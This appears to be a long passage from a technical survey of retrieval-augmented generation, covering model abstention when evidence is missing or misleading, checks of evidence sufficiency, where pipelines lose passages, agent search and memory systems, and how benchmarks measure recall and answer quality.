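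Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, measured abstention on unanswerable questions separately. They wrote 300 questions about features that the wiki for the video game Minecraft documented only after 31 March 2025, and let models search the wiki as it stood on that date. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the old pages cover only the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because an item missing from the old pages may still exist.

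They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. The table shows averages over all 40, followed by correct abstention rates for three configurations.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on 700 answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
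| Correct abstention, GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Correct abstention, Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Correct abstention, Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

On these questions, retrieval more than tripled correct abstentions. But with one search, about 30% of responses were still unsupported answers, not counting those that denied the premise.

Letting the models search again undid part of the gain and barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Repeated search helped in Belcak and colleagues' tests, where the documents contained the answers, but when the corpus has no answer, each new search can add text that looks like evidence.

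Correct abstention also fell when Thakur and colleagues retrieved ten chunks instead of five, and it fell for all 12 models tested when they added both query rewriting and reranking. Such changes, which are meant to improve retrieval, may reduce the share of questions with insufficient context but raise the share of those questions that models answer wrongly.

### Larger models and reasoning models

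More capable models are not reliably better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on false premises or lacked necessary details. In some mathematics and science questions, they deleted everything before the final sentence, which removed the facts needed to solve the problem. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average abstention.

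Training models to reason step by step worsened abstention by 24% on average. Two reasoning models abstained less often than the models they were trained from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave definite final answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports the same problem and finds that further training reduces but does not eliminate it.

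These results are from models released by 2025, but Thakur and colleagues found much the same in 2026. Among the open-weight models they tested, larger ones answered more accurately but did not abstain correctly more often. Newer models were no better at abstaining correctly than older ones. Turning reasoning on made 8 of 13 models abstain correctly less often without retrieval, but its effect with retrieval varied by model.

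Some models abstain often but at the wrong times. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited answerable questions and their passages to introduce flaws such as contradictions or missing information. The best model refused correctly 73.0% of the time with one document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted as correct only if the model named the right kind of flaw, so these scores understate how often models noticed a problem. GPT-4o refused all but 4.3% of the flawed single-document questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

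Evidence on the largest recent models is less direct. *Relay-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of reasoning without retrieval, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave only one wrong answer. It also gave fewer usable answers than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because its safeguards against misuse blocked some questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which does supply passages, also found that models differ widely in how often they abstain when the evidence is present. A firm therefore can't assume that one model's abstention rate will apply to another.

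### Missing, misleading and partial evidence

The easiest gap to notice is one where the prompt contains nothing that answers the question, as with many of the refusals on QASPER-MP. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared this case with others using 1,000 questions and three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt had five passages, under one of four conditions:

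- **Supportive:** only gold passages.
- **Degraded:** the gold passages and two related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** five related passages without the answer.
- **Misleading:** a gold passage with the correct name, date or number replaced by a plausible wrong one, and four related passages without the answer.

The models should answer under the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain under the other two. The table shows how often they answered with different instructions and checks. The "missing" column gives the highest rate for any combination of model and dataset, and the other two columns give averages.

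| Method | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 26.7% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 1.0% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with an answer from memory | 0.5% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check of the passages against an answer from memory | 0.9% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

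One instruction almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the misleading prompts, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The instruction also made the models stop answering some supportive prompts, 45.8% of which they had previously answered correctly.

The pump example is closer to the misleading condition than to the missing condition. Nobody tampered with clause 4.2, but without the notice it is a fluent, relevant passage that supports a wrong answer. Comparing that answer with the model's memory wouldn't help, because the model has no memory of a private notice, and both checks accept the answer from the passages when the answer from memory is weak.

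Setiawan's degraded prompts kept every gold passage and the missing prompts had none, so the experiment doesn't cover partial evidence. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, used prompts that often kept some of the evidence. Some prompts replaced a needed passage with a related one, some lacked a needed article, and others paired a question with a passage that nearly answered it. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer.

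On average, the models answered 63.6% of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence. The rates ranged from 40.0% for Phi-4, the most cautious model, to 99.3%. Phi-4 also refused 18.3% of the questions that had enough evidence. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 61% to 83%, compared with at most 1% in Setiawan's missing condition. The two studies differed in models, wording and answer format, but the evidence left in the prompts probably explains much of the gap.

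### Questions that are only partly covered

Grading a whole answer as right or wrong can hide differences between its parts. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, therefore asked three-part questions and graded each part separately. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough, but the reference material may cover only one or two of these points. The pilot tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each of 30 such cases.

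When given the material without further instructions, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. With this instruction, Llama withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover, while Haiku never did.

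These gaps were easy to find because the student asked about each part explicitly. The pump engineer asks whether the warranty covers the repair but doesn't ask whether anyone has amended clause 4.2, so a missing amendment would leave no part of the question visibly unanswered.

Even with the instruction, the models made a less obvious kind of error by stating the material more definitely than it was written, as when "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". With Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or strengthened claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found such claims in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Haiku and Llama had also appeared to differ in overall performance without the instruction, but this difference disappeared when Sonnet was the judge. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person,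 so it is better evidence that these errors occur than of how common they are.

### Checking for sufficiency before answering

A system can also have a separate program check the passages before the main model answers. To test such checks, Chen and colleagues paired prompts that had sufficient evidence with similar prompts that didn't, and measured how often a check scored the sufficient prompt higher. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

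Joren and colleagues' instructions scored 0.784 with the 2026 model GPT-6 Luna and 0.540 with a small local model. Chen and colleagues' own check, RINSE, scored 0.837. It combines three measures: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and how a small model's internal activations respond to the passages together. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so a system could run it on every prompt.

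The checks have to consider all the passages together. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that scoring each passage separately can't reveal a missing link between them. Separate scoring can also wrongly flag evidence as insufficient. The cheaper rater that Joren and colleagues used for selective answering split long contexts into pieces of 1,600 tokens and looked for one piece that was sufficient alone, so it could reject sufficient evidence that was spread across two pieces.

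Luna did worst on NeoQA, scoring 0.676 to RINSE's 0.773 on the same prompts. NeoQA's news stories are invented, so models can't know the answers from training. Its insufficient prompts lacked a needed article but kept others on the same events. NeoQA is therefore the test most like a retrieval miss on a multi-hop question, since the remaining articles still look relevant.

A high score on some other tests doesn't show that a check can recognise missing evidence, because simple counts can also score well. On SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about short passages, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when people had written those questions to fit the passage. On another dataset, counting the passages scored 0.891.

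When Chen and colleagues ran RINSE as a check before the 12 models answered, the models answered 51.1% of insufficient prompts, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient prompts, down from 86.1%. For 1,000 questions, 200 of which lack evidence, this would mean 25 fewer unsupported answers and about 62 fewer supported ones. Some of the lost unsupported answers would have been right and some of the lost supported ones wrong, but the check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a missing one.

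### Selective answering and training to abstain

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would throw away the many correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues instead fed the rater's label and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct into a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several inputs into a probability. It predicts how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the system abstains if that risk is above a chosen threshold. A hospital might set a lower threshold than a firm looking for ideas, and accept fewer answers as a result.

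Adding the rater's label to the model's confidence raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the model answered. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right, a gain of 5 percentage points would reduce its wrong answers from 140 to 105. Gemma 27B improved by more than 10% at some settings on HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark based on Wikipedia, but not at all on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly.

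Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 7B on MuSiQue questions, a fifth of which lacked sufficient context and had their answers changed to "I don't know". Afterwards the model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8% before training. Trust-Align 3B, a model that other researchers had trained to abstain, abstained too often. In Thakur and colleagues' tests it correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

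### Requiring citations

A developer can require the model to cite a passage for each claim, so that a reader or program can reject unsupported claims. This would catch an invented armour value for copper horse armour, because no passage contains it. However, models often leave out citations even when they have all the evidence, as GPT-5 did in Banerjee and colleagues' test. Rejecting every answer with incomplete citations would therefore discard many correct answers.

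Automatic checks of whether passages support an answer also have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested one that compares a small model's answer with the passages. It averaged 0.647 at telling sufficient from insufficient prompts, and scored 0.517 on NeoQA, which is close to guessing. Mohammadi found that RAGAS, a common measure of how well passages support a response, penalised statements such as "I don't have that information", because no passage states them. A system that used RAGAS to filter responses could therefore reject an honest statement that the needed information wasn't retrieved.

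Even perfect citations cover only the claims that the answer makes. The pump engineer could check both cited passages and find nothing wrong.

### Why a plausible but incomplete prompt can pass every check

Suppose two firms have the same manual and warranty terms, but only one of them has issued the notice. An engineer at each firm asks the same question, and the search returns the same five chunks. The two prompts are identical, so the model is equally likely to answer "yes, the repair is free" at either firm, even though that answer is correct at only one of them.

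The remedies above use only the question, the prompt, the answer and what the model remembers, which are all the same at both firms. An instruction to abstain doesn't help, because nothing in the prompt shows that a passage is missing. A sufficiency check will rate the two prompts equally, and it should accept both if it follows Joren and colleagues' definition. Selective answering relies on that rating and on the model's confidence, which is also the same, and the citations are equally valid. A method could still abstain on every question of this kind, but it would then withhold correct answers too. If the search misses an amendment for 5 of every 100 warranty questions, answering all of them produces five silent errors, while abstaining on all of them withholds 95 correct answers.

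Models may also treat the absence of a passage as evidence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gave models lists of conference papers that didn't cover everything the question asked about. The correct response was that the answer was unknown, but models often concluded that no matching paper existed. They made this mistake more often when the list was an incomplete selection than when it was complete for just part of the question's scope. The top five retrieved chunks are also an incomplete selection, so finding no amendment among them is weak evidence that none exists.

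A system needs information from outside the prompt to tell the two firms apart, such as the results of another search or a link from clause 4.2 to the notice. Without it, the model can still make the error easier to notice by replying that clause 4.2 gives 36 months of cover and that it has not checked for later amendments. The engineer would then know to look for amendments, but correct answers would carry the same warning.

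## Studies that trace where the evidence was lost

To fix a RAG system, a developer has to know where it loses passages. A better embedding model can't restore a sentence that the chunking program cut in half, and improving the chunks doesn't help if the system never runs a query that would retrieve them.

### Following a passage through the pipeline

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, traced a RAG system's wrong answers back to the stage that caused them. The system uses embedding search followed by a reranker. They sorted the errors into 16 types and illustrated each with a real case.

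Chunking can cut a passage in two. One question asked what platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The retrieved chunk mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and the sentence describing it as an online booking platform fell just outside the chunk. The model's answer was that the platform was not specified.

A chunk can also lose the name or date that its document supplied. In one example, a system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It needed a chunk explaining that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form. Because the chunk used "the country" instead of "the Philippines", the search ranked it too low, and the model gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

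A clearly worded passage may still rank too low because others crowd it out. When a question asked about the financing of two companies, every top chunk concerned the same one. The reranker can then discard what the search has found. To say which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the model needed both sentences. The search had found the eight-year one, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The model named the defendant with four years, while admitting that it had no sentence for the other. (A program can also drop passages later, while packing the prompt.)

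On 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, the system gave 832 wrong answers. Leung and colleagues then made two repairs. They cut chunks at the ends of sentences instead of at a fixed length, and they passed more chunks through to the model. An automatic classifier assigned each error to a stage:

| Stage | Errors before the repairs | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
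| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Errors that arose before the model wrote anything fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors hardly changed. Leung and colleagues made both repairs at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The classifier's labels are rough, matching the human annotators' choice of stage for only 57.8% of 377 errors. The annotators, who chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong, attributed 43% of errors to retrieval, compared with the classifier's 34%. By their count, three quarters of the errors began before generation.

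In this system the user's question is the only query. When a model writes its own queries, a passage can also be missed because the model never wrote a query for it.

### Passages that no query asked for

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that directs its own searches) that was asked, "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The answer requires two facts, that Frederick Douglass published the newspaper and that he married Helen Pitts, and the corpus contained both of the passages the agent needed. The agent searched for the newspaper, its publisher and "married" all at once. It found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper but didn't publish it, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

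A log of such a run shows that a passage is missing, but not why. Either no query could have retrieved it, or the agent never tried a query that would have. To distinguish the two, Wei and colleagues keep the search engine, corpus and model fixed and change only how the agent keeps track of its task. If the agent then retrieves a missing passage, a query could have found it in the original run too. If the passage is still missing, either explanation remains possible, because a query the agent hasn't tried might find it.

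Their change is a register of open sub-questions:

1. The agent searches once with the original question, and the model lists the sub-questions that it needs to answer in light of the results.
2. The agent picks an open sub-question and searches for it, using its notes on what is still missing.
3. The model marks the sub-question as resolved and records the supporting passages, or retires it if the evidence contradicts it.
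4. The agent answers once no sub-question is open, or gives a partial answer when it runs out of its 15 rounds or 128,000 tokens.

Ordinary code outside the model keeps open sub-questions from disappearing from the register and recorded evidence from being overwritten. The agent can also retire an entry, which helps when the register starts out wrong. For example, when asked when a musician's birthplace became the capital of Texas, the agent first wrote an entry about Houston. A passage then showed that the capital was Austin, so the agent retired the entry, confirmed that the musician was born in Austin and correctly answered 1839. Without the register, the agent answered 1836.

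Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with and without the register, and gave every wrong answer one cause:

| Cause | Without the register | With the register |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error or sub-question closed too early | 52 | 138 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 |
| Disagreement between two grading methods | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

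With another embedding model, the first row fell from 383 to 274 and the total from 577 to 572.

Every passage that the agent recovered with the register was already reachable, because the same search engine returned it from the same corpus. The two versions failed on partly different questions, so the drop of 148 is not the number of reachable passages. The passages still missing in the other 234 cases may also have been reachable.

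The total fell by only 18 because an agent that finds a passage may still misread it, abstain, or decide that it has enough when another passage is missing.

Part of the shift also comes from how the errors are labelled. If the agent marks a sub-question as resolved without having the evidence for it, Wei and colleagues count the wrong answer as a reasoning error. The version without a register never marks anything as resolved, so they count the same mistake there as a missing passage. If true reasoning errors had stayed at 52, the other 86 of the 138 errors labelled as reasoning errors would also have lacked a passage, and the real drop in missing-passage errors would be 62. In the extreme case, where all 138 lacked a passage, the drop would be 10.

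The accuracy figures don't depend on these labels. On MuSiQue, the share of correct answers rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, which implies a larger fall in errors than the separate failure count shows. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark, it rose from 59.8% to 74.3%. Extra reading can't explain that gain, because the agent retrieved about 4,000 tokens per question either way. But with the other embedding model, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by only half a point. Long chains of facts also remained difficult with the register. Passages the agent never retrieved accounted for 37% of the remaining failures on questions that needed two facts and 55% on those that needed four.

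### Facts discarded before the question arrived

Agents that work for weeks can't keep everything they read, so they have to decide what to store before they know what they will be asked. Search can't recover a fact discarded at that point because it is no longer in the corpus.

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) separated evidence discarded before the search from evidence the search missed. In each test, a system received ten short facts and kept only the last five. When a question arrived, a search chose three of those five for the prompt. The needed fact reached the model for 47.3% of the 300 questions, and the model answered 36.3% of all the questions correctly. It answered 73.7% correctly with all ten facts in the prompt and 74.7% with only the needed fact.

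The model was FLAN-T5-large, a small model from 2022 that got a quarter of the questions wrong even when its prompt held only the needed fact. A current model would probably make few such mistakes, but it couldn't look up a fact the system had deleted. In a larger run of 600 questions, which measured only whether the fact reached the prompt, all 319 failures happened because the system had deleted the fact. A stronger embedding search made no difference.

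That search was unusually easy, because each question named exactly one fact. Huang therefore repeated the test with ordinary sentences and real questions from SQuAD. The embedding search found the answer's sentence 97.7% of the time when the system kept everything and 53.3% of the time when it kept five sentences. The second figure was again the most any search could have achieved, because the system had discarded the answer's sentence in the other 46.7% of cases.

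Many memory systems compress what they read instead of deleting whole items. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems and used a model to trace each failure by comparing the original facts with what the system had stored and retrieved. In one case, a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored version mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one with his motivation at 5, the answering model hedged, saying he might tinker.

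In other cases the system had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it. In one, the stored fact was that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only from her hometown. The search returned a vaguer memory, that she writes them on "certain visits to places", and the model answered that she might write one from a coastal resort. In another, the system had stored three linked facts: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. When asked what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he adores, the system retrieved only the first fact and a memory about someone else's scarves, and the model guessed that he backs up files.

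Retrieving more memories helped when the search had failed, but did little when the summary had already left out the detail. Using a stronger model to write the memories mostly didn't help. Garg and colleagues also tried storing every conversation word for word, which prevented summary losses but made scattered facts harder to find together. Language models wrote all the test material to provoke particular failures, so the results don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use.

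### What the repairs gain and cost

In Anthropic's own 2024 tests, adding explanatory context to chunks prevented about a third of misses. Anthropic estimates that this costs $1.02 per million tokens, so the pump maker would pay about $41, once, to do it for its whole corpus.

In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) tested that method against simpler ones on 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. Any added text changes a chunk's embedding, so they included a control that attached headings from the wrong document. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and credits each of the top ten chunks for evidence that higher-ranked chunks haven't covered.

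| Chunks | Wikipedia | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed length, with a model's explanation | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Cut at section boundaries | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with another document's headings | 0.403 | 0.109 |

Splitting the text in the right places helped more than adding explanations did. Adding the right headings gave a further small gain. That gain came from the headings' content, since the wrong headings did nothing on Wikipedia and lowered the score on the papers. A model inferred the sections and headings from plain text, so the method doesn't require cleanly formatted documents.

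Explanations also take up space in the prompt. When Kuehlkamp and colleagues limited the prompt to 512 tokens, chunks with explanations covered less of the evidence than plain chunks (16.7% compared with 18.7% on Wikipedia). A program could use the explanations for searching and leave them out of the prompt, but then the prompt may not identify the company or year a chunk describes.

*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also found that context helps most when chunking has removed a lot of it. When the chunks were single propositions, including surrounding text in the embeddings improved searches by an average of 16% to 27%, depending on the embedding model. The gains were smaller and sometimes mixed when the chunks followed the document's structure.

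Hybrid search and reranking don't have to lengthen the prompt. In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' tests, reranking raised nearly every score by 0.04 to 0.06. But an outside reranking service would receive every candidate chunk, and 150 chunks of 800 tokens each come to 120,000 tokens per question.

A two-step search can lose evidence in its first step. Kuehlkamp and colleagues first chose the most promising sections, then ranked only the chunks inside them. On the research papers, the first step kept a section with the needed evidence at most 20% of the time, and the final score fell by 0.015.

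Query rewriting addresses both differences in wording and questions that ask about several things at once. Two separate searches might have found the financing of both companies in Leung and colleagues' example. Leung and colleagues recommend rewriting but didn't include it in their repairs. Wei and colleagues' comparison includes a related method, IRCoT, which uses the model's latest reasoning step as the next query. IRCoT answered 59.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 56.8% for a single search, but 26.1% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 29.0%. Each rewrite also needs a short call to a model.

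Letting a model choose its searches freely produced much larger gains on MuSiQue. The table compares the main fixes, but the percentages measure different things on different data, so only changes from the same source are comparable.

| Repair | Loss it addresses | Measured change | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context added to chunks | Missing names and dates | Misses fell from 5.7% to 3.7% (Anthropic) | 50 to 100 per chunk |
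| Lexical search added | Exact words ranked too low | Misses fell from 3.7% to 2.9% (Anthropic) | None in the prompt |
| Reranking | Passages just below the cut-off | Misses fell from 2.9% to 1.9% (Anthropic) | None in the prompt, but the reranker reads every candidate |
| Ten chunks instead of five | Passages just below the cut-off | Correct answers rose from 29.0% to 31.2% (Wei and colleagues) | About twice as many chunk tokens |
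| Searches directed by the model | Facts that depend on earlier findings | Correct answers rose from 29.0% to 44.9% (Wei and colleagues) | 5,015 retrieved per question |
| Register added to those searches | Forgotten sub-questions | Correct answers rose from 44.9% to 50.2% (Wei and colleagues) | 7,161 retrieved per question |

The register also raised the cost per question from $0.0034 to $0.0064, because the model has to write and update it.

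### When the model directs the search

With a single search, the developer decides how many chunks enter the prompt, so cost and exposure have known limits. An agent chooses its own queries, decides which results to open and judges when it has read enough, so what the model sees depends partly on its own choices. The access filter can still block forbidden documents if it runs on every search.

The amount varies widely. In Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, 19 models answered multiple-choice questions by following citations from a starting paper through an average of 311 others. Some questions needed one further paper and some needed two. The table shows how often four of the models opened every paper they needed, how many tokens they processed per question and how often they answered correctly. (The token counts include text that a model reread at each step.)

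| Model | Found the one paper | Found both papers | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.8% | 75.2% | 92,400 | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 67,500 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 110,500 | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 50.1% | 180,300 | 54.7% |

All 19 models were less likely to find everything they needed when a question required two papers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex often stopped too early, which accounted for 34% to 44% of their failures on two-paper questions. Gemini 3 Flash instead read more than any other model, and in 27.7% of runs it used up its 200,000 tokens before answering.

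Agents in other studies also often stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search-trained agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped on sites that steered them towards worse products. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. An agent that stops at the first plausible result gives whoever controls the ranking a lot of power, including someone who has planted documents in the corpus.

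Forcing every agent to search more would waste effort. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested Search-R1, a model trained to search, on 200 questions. It answered 18.5% correctly with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. When the model chose how many times to search, 27.3% of its searches came after it could already answer correctly. On ten questions, further searching turned a right answer into a wrong one.

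*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents kept querying sources they had judged useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgments.

*HALT* (2026) therefore uses a separate module to decide when to stop. The module compares the evidence found so far with the claims each step of the question should need. This can catch an agent that has one strong fact but lacks the next. But like other sufficiency checks, it could approve the pump engineer's prompt without the notice, and Wei and colleagues' register could close too early in the same way. A firm could add a standing entry to look for amendments to any clause the agent relies on. This would require an extra search for each clause, and the model would still decide when to mark the entry as resolved.

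## How benchmarks measure recall and whether it predicts answer quality

Calculating recall requires knowing how many passages a question needs. The pump question is designed to need three, but in a real corpus a person would have to read all 50,000 chunks to rule out a fourth. At a minute per chunk, that would take more than 800 hours for one question, and any new document could change the count.

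*How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) lists three ways around the problem of not knowing how many relevant documents exist: use a fixed set of questions with known relevant documents, estimate the total, or choose a measure that doesn't need it. LIMIT takes the first approach. Its documents were all invented, so the relevant ones are known.

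Even with a complete list, the tester has to decide what counts as finding everything. The benchmark BrowseComp+ deliberately repeats each answer in several documents. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a search system on it and measured 44% recall when they required every copy, but 80% when they required only one. The system answered 79% of the questions correctly, so the second figure describes its performance much better.

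### Pooling and other estimates

In pooling, assessors collect the top results of several search systems into a pool and judge only those. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. Suppose a question has 16 relevant passages and the pool contains eight of them. A system that returns six of those eight and no other relevant passages has a measured recall of 75%, but its true recall is 37.5%. A new system that returns only the eight relevant passages outside the pool has a measured recall of zero.

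Pooling is most likely to leave out the passages that are hardest to find. If every pooled system misses the pump maker's notice, the gold set has only two members, and a search that returns both gets a perfect score.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, has run a RAG competition since 2024. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 groups submitted 46 sets of search results for 105 requests. The assessors had time to judge only 22 requests, and only the three highest-priority submissions from each group. The best recall@100 was about 0.24. The cut-off at 100 results may partly explain the low score, because the requests were broad. If a request has 400 relevant passages, the top 100 results can include at most a quarter of them.

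Another estimate, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If one search finds n₁ relevant passages, a second finds n₂, and m passages appear in both, then

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

If one search finds 30 relevant passages, the other finds 20, and 12 are in both, the estimated total is 50. The formula assumes that the two searches succeed independently. In practice they tend to find the same easy passages, which makes m too large, the estimated total too small and the estimated recall too high. If both searches find the manual entry and clause 4.2 but miss the notice, the estimate is (2 × 2) / 2 = 2, which leaves out the notice.

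### Questions and judgements written by models

A developer can avoid the unknown total by starting from a chunk. A program picks the chunk, a model writes a question that it answers, and the developer checks whether the search returns that chunk. This takes little effort and works on a private corpus, but it tends to overstate how well the search works, because the model writes the question from the chunk and is likely to reuse its words. From the pump maker's notice, it might write "What is the current period in clause 4.2?" A lexical search would easily find the chunk from that question, but the engineer's question mentions neither the clause nor the period.

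Questions written from one chunk also never require combining several. If another chunk answers the question equally well, the search gets no credit for finding it. A set with only answerable questions can't show what a system does when the corpus has no answer. For example, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg et al., 2025) used only answerable questions, so it could count wrong refusals but not failures to refuse.

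Models can also replace the human assessors who judge relevance. At TREC 2025, five groups submitted 36 sets of model judgements, and the best had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human judgements. But when Upadhyay and colleagues scored systems using relevance labels from several models, the systems ranked in nearly the same order as with human labels. Errors on single passages partly cancel out when scores are averaged over many requests. Model judges are therefore better suited to choosing between search engines than to finding which passage a particular answer lacked.

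A person or model judging the notice's relevance may also get it wrong if they see only the notice and the question. A sentence that changes "the period in clause 4.2" looks irrelevant to a question about error TS-999 if the assessor hasn't read clause 4.2.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge and the order in which it sees the answers. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) had three models compare their system's answers to 20 requests with a baseline system's. Their system won 17.5% of the comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, 25.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate comparison of two of their systems, one won 37.7% of the decided cases when its answer came first and 76.7% when it came second.

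### Scoring answers by the facts they contain

Instead of counting passages, a tester can list the facts that a good answer should contain and check how many of them are there. Researchers call these facts nuggets, and *CoverageBench* (2026) traces the method to an earlier TREC competition on question answering. The 2025 RAG competition used it as follows:

1. Models extract facts from the documents judged at least loosely related to the request, and merge duplicates.
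2. They label each fact as vital or merely useful. In the more careful versions, human assessors then edit the list.
3. A person or a model decides whether the answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The strict vital score is the number of vital facts the answer fully supports, divided by the number of vital facts.

One request was about the effects of sport on society. In an illustration with three vital facts, the answer fully supported one, that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial, and only partly supported the other two, so its strict vital score was 1/3.

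The table shows how the scores of two leading systems changed as models did more of the evaluation. The 22 requests and the systems' answers stayed the same.

| Relevant documents chosen by | Facts listed by | Answers checked by | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Models, edited by people | People | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| People | Models, edited by people | A model | 0.48 | 0.50 |
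| People | Models | A model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Models | Models | A model | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Kun-Third scored highest in the fully human check but stated only 39% of the vital facts. Answers were limited to 400 words. Replacing the human checkers with a model raised both systems' scores by at least 9 points and put the second system ahead.

The 2026 competition asked for longer reports, of up to 1,024 words, drawn from about 563 million web documents. Zendel and colleagues, who entered seven systems, give these strict vital scores for the whole competition:

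| List of facts | Requests | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people from their own sense of a good answer | 17 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Written by people from documents | 25 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Written by models, for the same 25 requests | 25 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

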